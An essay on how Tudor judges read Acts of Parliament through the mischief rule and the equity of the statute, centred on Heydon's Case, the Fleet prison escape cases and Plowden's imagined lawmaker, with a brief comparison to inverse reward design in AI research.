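# The Mischief Rule and the Equity of the Statute as Ways of Inferring What Lawmakers Intended

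## Statutes, judges and cases the words did not foresee

The mischief rule and the equity of the statute are two related methods that English judges of the Tudor period (1485–1603) used to interpret Acts of Parliament. Under the mischief rule, a judge asked what problem had led Parliament to pass an Act, and read the Act as a remedy for that problem. Under the equity of the statute, a judge followed the reason for an Act where its wording suited a case badly, so he might apply the Act to a case the words left out or exempt one they covered. Lawyers defended both methods by arguing that they carried out the intent of "the makers", their term for the people who had enacted the statute.

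Both methods are older than the Tudors. The legal historian Baker (2021), in *English Law Under Two Elizabeths*, notes that British courts still treated the mischief rule as current law in the reign of Elizabeth II, although judges no longer speak of equity as a tool for reading statutes.

### Common law and statute

Tudor judges worked with two kinds of law, common law and statute. Judges had developed the common law over centuries by deciding cases. Nobody had enacted it and no single text contained it, so lawyers learned it from practice, argument and reports of earlier decisions. A statute was a fixed text that the monarch, the Lords and the Commons enacted together in Parliament. Parliament could change the common law whenever it chose. Roger Manwood, who presided over the Court of Exchequer as chief baron, said in 1591 that Parliament could do all things.

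According to Baker, lawyers revered the common law as accumulated wisdom and, despite the power of statutes, thought of them as a gloss that sometimes repaired or added to the common law but rarely replaced it. Edward Coke, the most famous law reporter of the age, warned that altering a fundamental point of the common law was dangerous, because generations of wise men had refined it and experience had proved it. Francis Bacon complained that statutes raised more doubts than the common law did, and he connected this with their being "a text law". This connection makes sense, because judges can restate an unwritten rule when a new case shows that the old statement of it was clumsy, but they cannot redraft an Act.

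Elizabeth I's parliaments passed few Acts by modern standards. Baker counts 273 public Acts from her 13 parliaments, an average of six a year, compared with sixty-seven a year under Elizabeth II. A third of the 273 dealt with particular places or trades, and only about one in eight touched private law. Even so, more than a third of the cases that Coke wrote up in his notebooks during the reign depended on the meaning of a statute. Coke chose which cases to record, so this figure shows where a leading lawyer found the hard questions, not what ordinary litigation was about. McCunn (2019), in *The interpretation of deeds and wills at common law, c. 1536–c. 1616*, finds that disputes over private documents reached the courts far more often than disputes over statutes.

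### When judges had made the statutes

Early statutes were short, probably in part because the people who applied them had often helped to make them and could explain any clause that proved obscure. The Statute of Gloucester of 1278, in the translation printed as *52. Edward I*, opens by recording that the king had summoned the more discreet men of his kingdom and provided for the fuller administration of justice. An old English text of the statute, reproduced by the research project Linguistic DNA, adds "expositions" that the king and his justices later made on some of its articles.

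In Aumeye's Case, in 1305, a judge claimed to know what a statute meant because he had helped to make it. Baker attributes the remark to William Bereford, a justice who later headed the Court of Common Pleas, where private subjects sued one another. Other historians have attributed it to Ralph de Hengham, the chief justice at the time. The judge was citing his own memory of making the statute as authority, which no later reader could do.

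By the time Elizabeth I attended her first Parliament, on 25 January 1559, no judge talked like that. The judges were there in their scarlet robes and still had some legislative work. The chief justices sat on Lords committees that read and amended bills, and a judge occasionally put in a bill of his own, as Manwood did in 1584. But Baker treats making law and declaring law as separate processes by this date, so even a judge who had improved a bill's wording in committee would have to interpret the finished Act as an outsider.

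The Acts had also changed. According to McCunn, judges in earlier centuries regarded statutes as isolated rulings, which they could extend, restrict or ignore as they saw fit. Under Henry VIII (1509–1547) Parliament set out to change society on a large scale. The statute book almost doubled in size, and the new Acts were longer and more precise. Many began with a preamble, which gave Parliament's reasons for acting. The preamble to a 1533 Act against appeals to Rome, printed in *74. Henry VIII*, is an example. In it, Parliament first recalled the laws that earlier kings had made to keep foreign powers out of English affairs. It then said that dangers had arisen which those laws did not plainly provide for, because people were taking disputes about wills, marriages and tithes to the Pope's courts, and only then turned to the remedy.

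Baker thinks these long preambles were meant to limit how freely judges could interpret statutes. The government of the 1530s also used preambles to present as settled fact what it wanted the country to accept, so a preamble is good evidence of the reasons Parliament was willing to give but weaker evidence of its actual motives.

Longer statutes were no clearer, partly because so many people had a hand in drafting them. A bill on lands given for the upkeep of highways and bridges had its second reading in the Commons on 24 February 1585 and went that afternoon to a committee in the hall of the Middle Temple, one of the London societies of lawyers. According to Dean, in *Public or Private?*, the committee replaced it with a completely new bill, which also went to a committee after its second reading on 9 March. Members also liked to add provisos, which are clauses making an exception or a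 reservation. William Fleetwood, a lawyer who sat in the Commons for much of the reign, told the House in 1585 that he had never seen bills "so illiterately drawn". Coke blamed legal questions on Acts that were overloaded with provisos and hurriedly corrected by men who knew little law. He thought few questions would arise if those who knew the common law drafted statutes in the old style.

Once the Crown dissolved a parliament, its members had no further office, so readers of such an Act could not ask its makers what they had meant, and the work of interpretation fell to the judges. According to an anonymous tract of 1589, which Baker quotes, judges had no voice in making laws but were the only people with a voice in expounding them. Parliament only occasionally passed a statute to explain an earlier one, as it did in 1543 for the Statute of Wills of 1540, which had allowed landowners to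 leave land by will.

The judges justified reading statutes through their own learning by arguing that the common law was older than any statute. Parliament had presumably legislated with it in mind, so a reader who did not know the old law could not tell what the new one was changing. Fleetwood, who wrote one of the first English treatises on interpreting statutes, said that such readers would "grope at it in the dark". Baker, who knows of four such treatises from Elizabeth's reign, warns that they all drew maxims from old cases whose judges had mostly stated no principle. Some of what looks like ancient doctrine is therefore an Elizabethan reconstruction of what medieval judges did.

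### Readings at the inns of court

Lawyers learned to work with statutes at the inns of court, the London societies where barristers trained and often lodged. The main exercise was the reading, a course of lectures on a statute. According to Lincoln's Inn, senior barristers gave readings twice a year, in Lent and in August, and a full course originally lasted about three and a half weeks. The Middle Temple, another of the inns, traces its readings to the 1430s. By its account, the reader recited a section of the statute, explained it and drew out its implications. More junior members stood at a wooden table called the Cupboard and argued invented cases on the section, and the argument continued over dinner.

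For a long time the readers kept to old statutes, such as Magna Carta and the legislation of Edward I. A student in the 1490s might therefore spend weeks on a few terse sentences that were two hundred years old. He could parse them and still not know what they were for, because the problem that had prompted them was long forgotten. To deal with this, the inns expected readers by the end of the fifteenth century to explain a statute's remedy by first identifying the mischief that had existed before it. This finding comes from Baker's earlier history of Tudor law. Bray (2021), in *The Mischief Rule*, uses it to show that the idea was a staple of English legal education well before Heydon's Case of 1584, which made it famous and set out four questions for a judge to ask.

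*Francis Moore's Reading on The Statute of Charitable Uses* (1967) reproduces Coke's list of what he admired in the old readings. The first item is that the readers declared what the common law had been before the statute, and the last is that they read so as to suppress "subtill inventions to creepe out of the statute". Coke complained that the readers of his own day did the reverse and gave all their study to finding clever ways around the text. He regretted the change and may well flatter the earlier readers, but fifteenth-century evidence supports his first point. His complaint also shows that knowing what a statute was for does not make a lawyer loyal to it, since the same knowledge can help someone evade it.

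### Mischief, equity and the makers

"Mischief" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Bray defines it as the problem that existed before the statute together with the deficiency in the law that allowed it. In the preamble of 1533, the problem is the delay and harm that appeals to Rome were causing, and the deficiency is that the earlier Acts had not plainly provided for them. Bray also distinguishes the mischief, which lies in the past and prompts the legislature to act, from the statute's purpose, which is an aim for the future. An interpreter can easily inflate a purpose into something much grander than removing the original trouble.

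The equity of the statute belonged to the common law and was unrelated to the separate body of rules, also called "equity", of England's Court of Chancery. It came from Aristotle's idea that a lawgiver has to speak in general terms, which sometimes go wrong in a particular case. The Elizabethan reporter Edmund Plowden accordingly described equity as a correction of the law where it is defective because it is too general, in a passage that *The Equity of a Statute* quotes. On its own, that description covers only exceptions. Tudor lawyers also used the word for extensions, where a judge applied a statute to an unnamed case, one that its words did not mention but that its reason might reach.

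The words of a rule can cover too much or too little. Suppose an office manager tapes a note to the shared fridge: "Food left in this fridge on Friday evening will be thrown away." The week before, somebody's curry had sat there over a long weekend and stunk out the kitchen, and the cleaner had not felt entitled to throw it out. The smell is the problem the note is meant to solve, and the cleaner's lack of authority is the gap it is meant to fill. On Friday the cleaner finds an unopened jar of mustard in the fridge and an open pot of fish soup on the counter beside it. Going by the words alone, the cleaner would throw away the mustard, which will keep for a year, and leave the soup, which by Monday will smell far worse than the curry did. A cleaner who reads the note in light of what prompted it will keep the mustard and pour away the soup.

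Most people would probably approve, but the cleaner has taken two risks. The first is being wrong about the mischief. If the manager wrote the note because a technician was coming on Saturday to defrost the fridge, then the mustard has to go and the note has nothing to do with the soup. The note's words are the same in both stories, so the cleaner's reading is only as reliable as the evidence about the background. The second risk is to the owner of the soup, who read the note, saw that it mentioned only the fridge, and relied on it. That person has a complaint even if the cleaner guessed the manager's wishes perfectly, because people have to go by the rule they can read.

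Tudor judges ran both risks with more at stake, since their decisions could settle who owned an estate or who went to prison. They also knew less about the lawmakers than the cleaner knows about the manager, whom the cleaner can telephone on Monday. Their practice raises the general question of whether a written rule is best read as evidence of what its makers wanted, given what they had in view when they wrote it.

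Inverse reward design, a method that AI researchers proposed in 2017, applies to one kind of written rule, the reward function, which is the formula a designer uses to score an AI system's behaviour. The system treats this formula as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Neither Baker nor Bray compares this method with the work of Tudor judges, so the comparison has to rest on how closely the steps of the two procedures match.

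## Heydon's Case: the dispute, the four questions and the result

The Court of Exchequer decided Heydon's Case, a dispute over land in Devon, in the Easter term of 1584. The Crown accused Heydon of intruding on its land. Heydon relied on a lease from the previous owner, and the court had to decide whether an Act of 1539 had made that lease void. The main account is Coke's printed report. An online copy, judy.legal's *Heydon's Case*, wrongly dates the case to January 1684. Charles II was king then, but the report ends with a judgment for a queen.

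### The college, the Wares and the lease

The land belonged to a college of canons at Ottery. In 1506 or 1507 the college granted part of it to a man called Ware and his son for their lives. They held it by copyhold, a tenure based on the customs of the local manor. Two other tenants, whom Coke calls only S. and G., occupied the rest at the college's will, meaning the college could evict them at any time. On 12 January 1539 the college leased all of this land to Heydon for eighty years, at the customary rents.

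Henry VIII was then closing the monasteries and taking their property. A house that expected to lose its land had an incentive to grant a very long lease, take a lump sum from the tenant at once, and leave the Crown to wait out the term at a fixed rent. Parliament met in April 1539 and passed an Act that secured the king's title to the houses he had already taken and to any that closed later. Ottery was one of the later ones, and Tracing the Past's *Ottery St Mary*, a history of the church building, dates the college's formal dissolution to 1545.

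For houses that were still open, the Act cancelled certain leases made after the Parliament began or in the year before it. Such a lease was void if the house had normally kept the land for its own use, if somebody already had an "estate or interest for life" or for years in the land, or if the lease did not reserve the rent that had been usual for the past twenty years. A house would be unlikely to grant a lease like this in the ordinary course of business. A lease that met none of these conditions was valid, even if the Crown wanted it cancelled.

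Heydon's lease was made less than four months before the Parliament opened, so the Act applied to it. The Crown could not rely on the rent to void the lease, because the jury found that Heydon owed the ancient and accustomed rents. The jury did not say that these had been the rents for the past twenty years, but the court presumed so because nobody had shown otherwise. The Crown's case therefore depended on whether the Wares had an estate for life when the college granted the lease. If they did, Heydon's lease of their land was void.

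The Wares had nothing to gain from the suit, because the jury found that their tenancy had already ended when Heydon took possession. Bray describes the clause about existing estates as a protection, and it may have protected the Wares while they were alive, but by 1584 it helped only the Crown.

### Why copyhold was doubtful

Many English farmers were copyholders. A copyholder held his land from the lord of a manor and proved his title with a copy of the entry in the manor court's roll. Depending on the custom of the manor, he might hold for life, for several lives, or with a right to pass the land to his heirs. But the common law had traditionally regarded him as a tenant at the lord's will. Thomas Littleton, a fifteenth-century judge who wrote the standard treatise on landholding, said that a copyholder whose lord evicted him could only petition the lord.

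The law had changed by Elizabeth's reign. As Coke later summarised it, a copyholder could sue his lord for trespass in the royal courts, because it was against reason for the lord to judge his own case. The copyholder still could not use the older actions that protected freeholders, since he had no freehold.

Coke records that the judges and counsel often debated whether the Wares' tenancy counted as an estate for life, but he does not give their speeches. The arguments on each side are easy to reconstruct. To a common lawyer, an estate for life was a freehold, and the Wares did not have one. If they were legally tenants at will, they were in the same position as S. and G., and nothing in the Act prevented a house from leasing land that a tenant at will occupied. The Crown could reply that the college had granted the Wares their land for two lives and that custom bound it to keep the bargain.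 Each side could quote the verdict, which described the Wares as holding "for their lives, at the will of the lord, according to the custom".

Coke does not mention another clue in the Act, a separate clause that confirmed grants "by copy" for lives as long as they followed local custom and kept the old rent. The stronger inference from this clause favours the Crown. Parliament needed to protect new copyholds for lives only if its general words about grants "for life" would otherwise have cancelled them, which suggests that the drafters already thought of a copyhold for lives as a kind of estate for life. The inference is not conclusive, since members of Parliament often added provisos out of caution. Heydon could also have argued from the clause that Parliament named copyhold when it meant copyhold, and had not named it in the clause about existing estates.

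### The four questions

The barons, as the judges of the Exchequer were known, decided unanimously for the Crown. According to Coke's printed report, they resolved that a judge interpreting any statute should consider four things. The report then answers each of them for the Act of 1539:

1. What was the common law before the Act? Religious houses could lease their land for as many years as they pleased.
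2. What was the mischief, for which the common law did not provide? When houses saw that they would be dissolved, they made long and unreasonable leases.
3. What remedy did Parliament choose? It made void any lease of land in which an earlier estate or interest for life or years still existed.
4. What was the true reason of the remedy? A house did not need to make a new lease while a former one continued.

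The judge then had to read the Act in the way that would suppress the mischief and advance the remedy. He also had to defeat "subtle inventions and evasions" by which people might keep the mischief going for private benefit. In doing this he followed the true intent of the Act's makers, who had acted for the public good.

The fourth answer did most to settle the case. A second lease was suspicious because the new tenant could not yet use the land, so a house managing its property in the ordinary way had little reason to grant one. This was true whether the land was already held by a copyholder for two lives or by a freeholder for life. If the Wares' tenancy and Heydon's lease were both valid, the result would be the "doubling of estates" that Parliament had tried to prevent. The barons therefore held that the copyhold was an estate for life within the Act, that Heydon's lease of the Wares'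 land was void, and that the Queen should have judgment.

The jury had not found that the canons of Ottery meant to cheat anyone. The canons had charged Heydon the usual rents, and their college survived for about six more years. The barons did not need a finding of fraud, because they thought that doubling estates implied deceit in itself. They took the mischief to be the conduct of religious houses in general shortly before their dissolution. Once they had interpreted the Act in light of that mischief, the motives of these canons made no difference.

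The questions also limited what the Crown could win. Heydon's eighty-year lease of the land that S. and G. occupied would have kept the Crown out for as long as his lease of the Wares' land, so a judge who looked only at the mischief might have cancelled both. But Parliament had not made every long lease void, and its remedy did not cover the land that S. and G. occupied, because they had no estate for life or years and the rent was in order. The barons' ruling mentions only the parcels that the Wares had held. Coke does not say what happened to the rest, but on the court's reasoning Heydon's lease of it should have remained good.

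### When general words reached copyhold land

More than half of Coke's report deals with when general words in Acts of Parliament, such as "lands" and "estates", included copyhold land. Much of the land in England was copyhold, so this question mattered to far more people than Heydon's lease did.

The court presumed that an Act's general words did not extend to copyhold if the Act would change the tenure, the services a tenant owed or the interests in the land in a way that harmed the lord, the tenant or the custom of the manor. If Parliament had made the Act for the general good and it would do no such harm, its general words "many times" included copyhold. Chief Baron Manwood and his colleagues tested the presumption on several chapters of the Statute of Westminster II of 1285.

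The chapter known as De Donis allowed a donor to give land so that it would pass only to the recipient's descendants, an arrangement called an entail. Manwood gave several reasons for holding that it did not apply to copyhold. A person who received entailed land held it from the donor and owed him services, so a copyholder who created an entail would put a new tenancy between the lord and the land. Copyholders had also been mere tenants at will "as the law was then taken", and Manwood did not believe that the statute's makers had meant such humble estates to be entailed to the lords' disadvantage. He also noted that De Donis protected the donor's wishes as expressed in a charter, so it concerned land that a person could give by charter.

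Manwood's last reason was practical. The owner of an entailed freehold could break the entail by a fine or a common recovery, collusive lawsuits that lawyers had adapted for the purpose, but neither worked for copyhold. If copyhold could be entailed, the holder could not sell land to pay his debts or to provide for his wife and younger children, and Manwood predicted a great deal of litigation. The whole court agreed with him.

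Counsel objected that some manors had long allowed copyholders to make grants of this kind. They argued that even if the statute could not create an entail of copyhold by itself, the statute and the custom together could. Manwood answered that a valid custom had to be older than legal memory, which lawyers counted from 1189. Entails had existed only since 1285, so no custom of entailing copyhold could be old enough. He said those manors had instead allowed an older kind of conditional gift that the common law had recognised before the statute.

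Another chapter of the same statute gave creditors who had won a judgment for debt the writ of elegit, which let them take over part of the debtor's land until they had recovered their money. The court excluded copyhold from this chapter as well. By custom, nobody could acquire copyhold land unless the existing tenant surrendered it to the lord and the lord admitted the newcomer. The writ would have forced a stranger on the lord without his consent.

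The court did extend two other chapters to copyhold. One concerned the writ of cui in vita, which let a widow recover her land if her husband had disposed of it during the marriage. The other helped a tenant with a limited interest, such as a life tenant, recover land from someone wrongfully keeping it. These remedies were useful to copyholders and did not harm the lord's interests. The courts later treated the Acts against recusants, people who refused to attend Church of England services, in much the same way. The Crown could take the profits of a recusant's copyhold but acquired no estate in the land, so the lord did not get a new tenant and still received his rent.

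The same approach could therefore bring copyhold within one chapter of a statute and keep it out of another, although neither chapter mentioned it. The outcome depended on how much each reading would disturb arrangements Parliament had not addressed. Coke does not expressly apply the presumption to the Act of 1539, but the result is consistent with it. Cancelling Heydon's lease took nothing from any copyholder, altered no custom of the manor, and benefited the lord, who was now the Queen.

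In 1596 the Court of King's Bench gave a narrow reading to a clause in the Act of 1539 that freed former monastic land from tithes, the customary payments to the Church. A tenant of Lord Cobham claimed the exemption for land of a college at Maidstone, which the Crown had acquired under a different Act in 1547. The words seemed to help him, since the Act of 1539 covered houses that came to the king by surrender, forfeiture and similar routes "or by any other means". The judges held that the clause did not cover his case. They reasoned that the list contained lesser means of transfer, and that Parliament would not have left its own Acts, the highest means of all, to a vague phrase at the end. They also thought it absurd to apply the exemption to a later statute that the makers could not have foreseen "without the spirit of prophecy".

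### Manwood's remark and Coke's printed version

The four questions may be as much Coke's work as the court's. Coke made a manuscript note of the case and published his report in 1602, eighteen years after the decision. Baker, who translates the key passage of the manuscript, describes the printed version as "reworded and expanded".

In the manuscript passage, Manwood says he knows of no fixed principle for interpreting statutes, whether they are penal or beneficial, and whether they restrict or enlarge the common law. He says a judge should consider only the mischief that existed before the statute and the remedy Parliament intended, and should then read the statute to repress the mischief and advance the remedy, according to Parliament's intent. The passage does not list four questions or include the printed version's language about subtle evasions, private benefit and adding "force and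 life" to the cure.

The printed version also has a different emphasis. Manwood was rejecting a doctrine that Baker traces back to at least 1493, when lawyers already described it as a common principle. Under this doctrine, judges read a statute strictly if it imposed penalties or restricted the common law, and generously if it was beneficial. In print, Manwood's objection survives only as a parenthesis applying the four questions to statutes of every kind, and his remark against fixed rules had itself become the best-known rule in the subject.

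The older doctrine would have given Heydon a good argument. The Act restricted a freedom that religious houses had enjoyed at common law, and it deprived him of a lease with decades still to run. A judge who classified it as restrictive would have read "estate for life" strictly, in its technical sense, and left copyhold out. But the Act was also beneficial, at least to the Crown. Edward Hake, an Elizabethan lawyer whose treatise Baker discusses, saw this difficulty in every statute, since each was penal to someone and beneficial to someone else. Hake tried to save the distinction by asking whether a statute benefited the majority. Manwood instead dropped the classification and examined the mischief each statute was meant to remedy.

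He did not persuade everyone. The historian Samuel Thorne thought the old distinction was a rule of primary importance, and argued that lawyers would not have kept refuting it if it had been weak. Baker is more doubtful, since lawyers had conceded more than once that judges could extend even a penal statute. Manwood did not abandon the idea of benefit entirely. In the copyhold part of the printed report, the court extends chapters of the 1285 statute "by a favourable interpretation" because they help copyholders and do not harm lords. But the court now considers the effect on particular people and no longer labels the whole statute.

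### Recognition or extension

Lawyers have often read Heydon's Case as a bold decision, in which the judges stretched the Act to cover copyhold, a tenure it did not mention, so that nobody could evade its purpose. Coke's language about suppressing evasions encourages this reading, as does the traditional view of copyhold as a tenancy at will. If "estate for life" could only mean a freehold, the judges did extend the Act to a case it did not name.

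Bray disagrees, arguing that the status of copyhold had already changed and that the barons were recognising the change by treating it, for this purpose, like freehold. He points out that two judges of the Common Pleas had reached the same result about twenty years earlier. His account also explains why Coke's report discusses copyhold at such length. The discussion of entails and writs would be a digression if the court mainly wanted to stop evasion, but it makes sense if the court was working out how far copyhold's new status went.

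Bray also argues that the Act no longer needed to be read broadly, because the monasteries had been gone for more than four decades. This is the weakest part of his case. No monastery could make another lease in 1584, but Heydon's would have lasted until at least 1619, so the Crown was still suffering from the old ones. The barons also had recent reasons to be suspicious of doubled leases. Surviving colleges and clergy were still granting new leases long before the old ones expired, contrary to the intent of an earlier statute, when Parliament passed an Act against the practice in 1576.

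Bray's explanation also has a problem with timing, because it relies on changes in the status of copyhold in the decades after the Act of 1539. Manwood interpreted De Donis according to the status of copyhold in 1285. If he had been equally strict with the Act, he would have asked what copyhold was in 1539. A court that read the Act in light of later changes was updating it, which is hard to describe as following its makers' intent. The clause about grants by copy eases the problem, because it suggests that the makers themselves had classed copyholds for lives with other estates for life.

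Bray's reading is still the better one on the whole. The barons said that the Wares' tenancy was an estate for life "within the words and meaning" of the Act, not that the Act had omitted copyhold and its reason required them to supply it. "Estate for life" had a technical sense that excluded the Wares and a looser sense that included them, and the barons used the mischief to choose between the two. The manuscript passage supports this more modest account because it lacks the language that sounds most like a licence to go beyond the text.

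## The equity of the statute: adding cases and making exceptions

In Heydon's Case the words of the Act could bear the meaning that the barons gave them. When no meaning of the words would give the result that the reason for a statute seemed to require, lawyers appealed to the statute's equity. In 1628 Coke defined this equity as a construction by which judges extend a statute's remedy to cases outside its letter but within "the same mischief or cause of the making". He justified it by saying that lawmakers "could not possibly set down all cases in express terms". *The Equity of a Statute*, which quotes the passage, notes that Coke described only one side of the doctrine, since judges also made exceptions for cases that the letter covered.

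A judge who followed Coke's definition had to identify the statute's mischief and decide whether a case the statute did not name involved the same one. If it did, he applied the remedy that Parliament had already chosen, and the definition did not allow him to devise a better one.

Coke's justification goes back to Aristotle's point about general laws. Aristotle called the correction of such laws *epieikeia*, which English lawyers translated as "equity". Edelman's *The Equity of the Statute* quotes a passage in which Aristotle says that a lawmaker goes by the majority of cases, knowing that the rule will be wrong in some of the others. Aristotle blamed neither the law nor the lawmaker for these errors, because he thought human conduct too varied for general rules to fit every time. This reasoning allowed judges to correct an Act without accusing Parliament of a mistake.

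Adding cases to a statute fits this account poorly. Aristotle's equitable man accepts less than his share even though the law is on his side, whereas a litigant who asked a judge to extend a statute usually wanted more than its words gave him.

Christopher St German, a lawyer of the Middle Temple, distinguished exceptions from additions in a dialogue between a doctor of divinity and a student of English law, which Wythepedia's *Doctor and Student* dates to 1528. He wrote that the law of reason or the intent of a statute's makers sometimes frees a person from the statute's rigour. He also reported that English lawyers often spoke of "an equity derived upon certain statutes", which he said had quite another effect from the equity people sought in Chancery. By this statutory equity he probably meant adding cases to a statute. In a 1502 case that Baker cites, for example, the argument was that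 a man came within a statute "by the equity" because he was within its makers' intention.

### The warden of the Fleet

The standard example of adding cases begins with an Act of 1378 about the Fleet, a London prison that held people who had lost lawsuits over money and had not paid. *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (Alexander, 1912) prints the Act. Parliament first recited that the warden often let these prisoners out, either on bail or accompanied only by a "baston", an officer of the prison, and that they went into the country to trade and stayed out for days and nights at a time. Their creditors had neither agreed to this nor been paid, and Parliament called it a "great mischief and undoing of many people".

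The Act forbade the warden to let such a prisoner out until the prisoner had satisfied the creditor, unless the king commanded it. A warden who disobeyed would lose his office, and the creditor could recover from him "by Writ of Debt", so the warden might have to pay the debt himself.

Parliament had named one gaoler and one form of action, and had described the offence as "suffering" prisoners to leave. Judges eventually extended the Act on all three points. In 1428 they accepted that a creditor could sue the warden by bill, a written complaint made directly to a court, although the Act mentioned only a writ. Baker explains that this affected jurisdiction, because only the Court of Common Pleas could hear a suit for debt begun by writ. Creditors could now choose between courts, but the warden was liable for the same conduct as before.

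The judges also held the warden liable when a prisoner escaped against the warden's will, although Parliament had complained in 1378 only of deliberate acts. A creditor lost his remedy against the debtor once the debtor was out of custody, whether the debtor had climbed over a wall or the warden had opened the gate. The judges were now considering the harm to creditors and no longer what the warden had done wrong.

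Finally, they applied the Act to every gaoler who held debtors under a court's judgment, reasoning that it made little sense to confine such a useful protection for creditors to one prison. A lawyer named Port included this rule in a collection of statutes and their "equities" in about 1495, and by the mid-sixteenth century it was too well established to reopen. Baker calls the extension "an extraordinary leap from the particular to the general" and attributes the Act's narrow wording to a draftsman who had not thought in terms of principle.

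The rest of the Act suggests that the draftsman may have meant to limit it to the Fleet. According to the text in Alexander, people in other prisons were falsely confessing that they owed money to the king, because this got them moved to the Fleet, "there to have greater Liberty of Prison than elsewhere". Parliament ordered officials to send these people back until they had satisfied their real creditors. So in 1378 the Fleet was notoriously lax and other prisons were stricter, which is a good reason for an Act about the Fleet. Parliament also knew how to legislate for gaolers in general, since an Act of 1285, which the Maryland State Archives reproduce, had made any sheriff or keeper of a gaol liable in debt if he released a master's imprisoned servant without the master's consent.

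There are still some arguments for the extension. A creditor's loss was the same whichever prison the debtor left, and once the warden of the Fleet had to be strict, debtors would look for an easier gaoler elsewhere. Baker also knows of numerous medieval cases in which courts held gaolers liable for escapes without relying on any statute. He suggests that the judges would have done better to treat the Act as confirming a wider common-law rule. They would not then have had to attribute to Parliament a plan for all prisons that it had shown no sign of having.

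By Elizabeth's reign, sheriffs were liable for escapes and usually had more money than their prisoners, so litigants alleged escapes in circumstances far from those in the recital of 1378. If a sheriff brought a prisoner to Westminster by a roundabout road, or let him out for a night on trust, they argued that the prisoner had escaped in law and that the sheriff owed the debt, even though the prisoner had appeared on the right day. The judges rejected this argument, relying on old cases rather than on any principle for reading statutes.

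### Sheriffs' promises and lists of examples

In 1585 the judges extended a fifteenth-century statute about the bonds that sheriffs took, which were written promises under seal, to cover oral promises too. Chief Justice Wray reasoned that a statute that extended to a greater mischief must also extend to a lesser one.

This argument is weak as a general principle. A council that bans lorries from an old bridge has not banned bicycles, and Parliament might well act against a serious abuse while leaving a minor one alone. A better argument would have been that a sheriff could otherwise get round the statute by taking the same promise by word of mouth. That argument depends on how easily one practice could replace the other, and little on the relative size of the two mischiefs.

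In Vernon v. Vernon (1573), Justice Monson had to decide whether a statute covered a case missing from Parliament's list. The Statute of Uses of 1536 concerned land that one person held for the benefit, or "use", of another. Parliament had not listed the remainder in use, an interest of this kind that would begin only when an earlier one ended. Monson held that the statute's equity covered it anyway, because Parliament had meant the listed instances as examples and not as a complete definition. He could point to the statute De Donis, in which Parliament had described some kinds of entail without, in the judges' view, excluding others.

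A list can just as easily support the opposite inference, that Parliament left out what it did not want. The judges drew that inference in the tithe case of 1596, where they saw a reason why the list stopped where it did. Monson evidently saw no such reason in the Statute of Uses.

### When the words covered too much

In his eighteenth-century *Commentaries*, which became the standard introduction to English law, Blackstone illustrated exceptions with a story from Cicero that Edelman retells. Under the law in the story, people who abandoned a ship in a storm lost all their property in it. During one storm, everyone left except a passenger who was too sick to move. The ship drifted safely into port, and he claimed everything on board. Blackstone reported that people generally agreed he should not have it. The law was presumably meant to reward people who stayed to save the ship, and he had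 stayed only because he could not leave.

Parliament had imposed a penalty on parsons who did not live in their parishes. Goodale v. Butler (1598) concerned a parson who was absent because he was in prison. As Baker explains the decision, it was reasonable to suppose that Parliament had not intended the penalty for him. The penalty gave parsons a reason to live among their parishioners, but it could not have that effect on one who was in prison. The case would be harder if the parson had got himself imprisoned to avoid his parish, or had at least behaved in a way that made prison likely.

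In Milborn's Case (1587) the judges made a broader exception. A statute of 1285 required local residents to compensate the victims of highway robbery, without distinguishing between day and night. The judges held that the residents did not have to pay for robberies at night, when respectable people were in bed. The liability presumably encouraged residents to watch the roads and chase robbers, and they could do neither while asleep. Baker counts this among the broadest examples of equitable interpretation from the period, though the judges attributed the exception to the "reason" of the common law and did not call it equity.

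The result is hard to reconcile with the Fleet cases. A traveller robbed at night lost as much as one robbed by day, so a judge who considered only the victim would have made the residents pay. Judges had taken that approach with creditors when they held gaolers liable for escapes the gaolers had tried to prevent. In Milborn's Case they considered instead whether the residents could have done anything about the robbery. A gaoler's office may justify the difference, because he had taken on the duty of keeping prisoners in. But each statute had both a victim and a payer, and a judge cannot tell from Coke's definition whose position to consider.

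St German gives an example in which the reason for a rule fails but the rule still applies. In the extracts that the Ames Foundation's *The Idea of Law c. 1500* reprints, the student states that a law based on a presumption does not bind in conscience if the presumption is untrue. He applies this to a man of twenty who has sold some land and used the money to buy land worth more. The law allowed people under twenty-one to undo such a sale because it presumed they could not manage their affairs. This man plainly could, so the student thinks the man cannot in good conscience take back the land he sold.

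The doctor disagrees. Under the law's maxims the contract is void, so the young man may take the land back if he returns the price and pays reasonable expenses. The student concedes. Although they are discussing conscience and not the equity of a statute, the doctor's answer points to a problem for anyone making exceptions. A fixed age is useful because buyers and courts do not have to find out how sensible each seller is. An exception for sensible nineteen- and twenty-year-olds would be consistent with the reason for protecting the young, but it would defeat the purpose of the age limit by requiring buyers and courts to make that judgment.

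### Plowden's imagined lawmaker

The fullest contemporary explanation of the doctrine is Plowden's note to Eyston v. Studd, a 1574 case. A married woman owned land in her own right. She and her husband conveyed it to a third party, who granted it back to the couple with an entail in favour of the children they had together. They had a son, and then the husband died. The widow remarried and conveyed the land for the benefit of herself and her new husband. The son claimed the land under an Act of 1495, arguing that his mother had forfeited it.

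The whole court rejected his claim, although the letter of the Act covered it. Parliament had wanted to prevent a widow from taking land that came from her husband and using it to disinherit his heirs. This land had come from the widow herself, and the judges thought it contrary to all reason to stop her from disposing of her own inheritance after her husband's death.

Plowden compared the letter of a statute to a body and its sense and reason to a soul. He also compared them to the shell and kernel of a nut. The sense might be narrower than the letter, as in Eyston v. Studd, or wider, as in the Fleet cases. He advised the reader to find out which by "suppos[ing] that the law-maker is present" and asking him about the doubtful case. The reader must then answer as he imagines the lawmaker would have.

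For Eyston v. Studd, the reader would ask the lawmaker whether a widow should forfeit land that had been hers before the family settlement. The answer is easy to predict because nothing in the lawmaker's reason for the Act counts against her. The reader only has to predict a reply, so the test can be applied even to a case that nobody in Parliament considered.

Baker compares Plowden's test to the "officious bystander" of modern contract law, who suggests a term while the parties are bargaining and is told by both that it goes without saying. He thinks the test works only when the answer is that obvious, for instance when the drafting is clearly mistaken. In harder cases the judge asks the question and answers it himself, and the test gives him no way to notice when he has started giving his own view instead of the lawmaker's.

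Matthew Bacon, who repeated the test in an eighteenth-century digest of English law, described the imagined lawmaker as "an upright and reasonable man". This description rules out foolish and corrupt answers, but it also makes the lawmaker sound much like a good judge. A judge who finds a result unreasonable can therefore always conclude that the lawmaker would have agreed.

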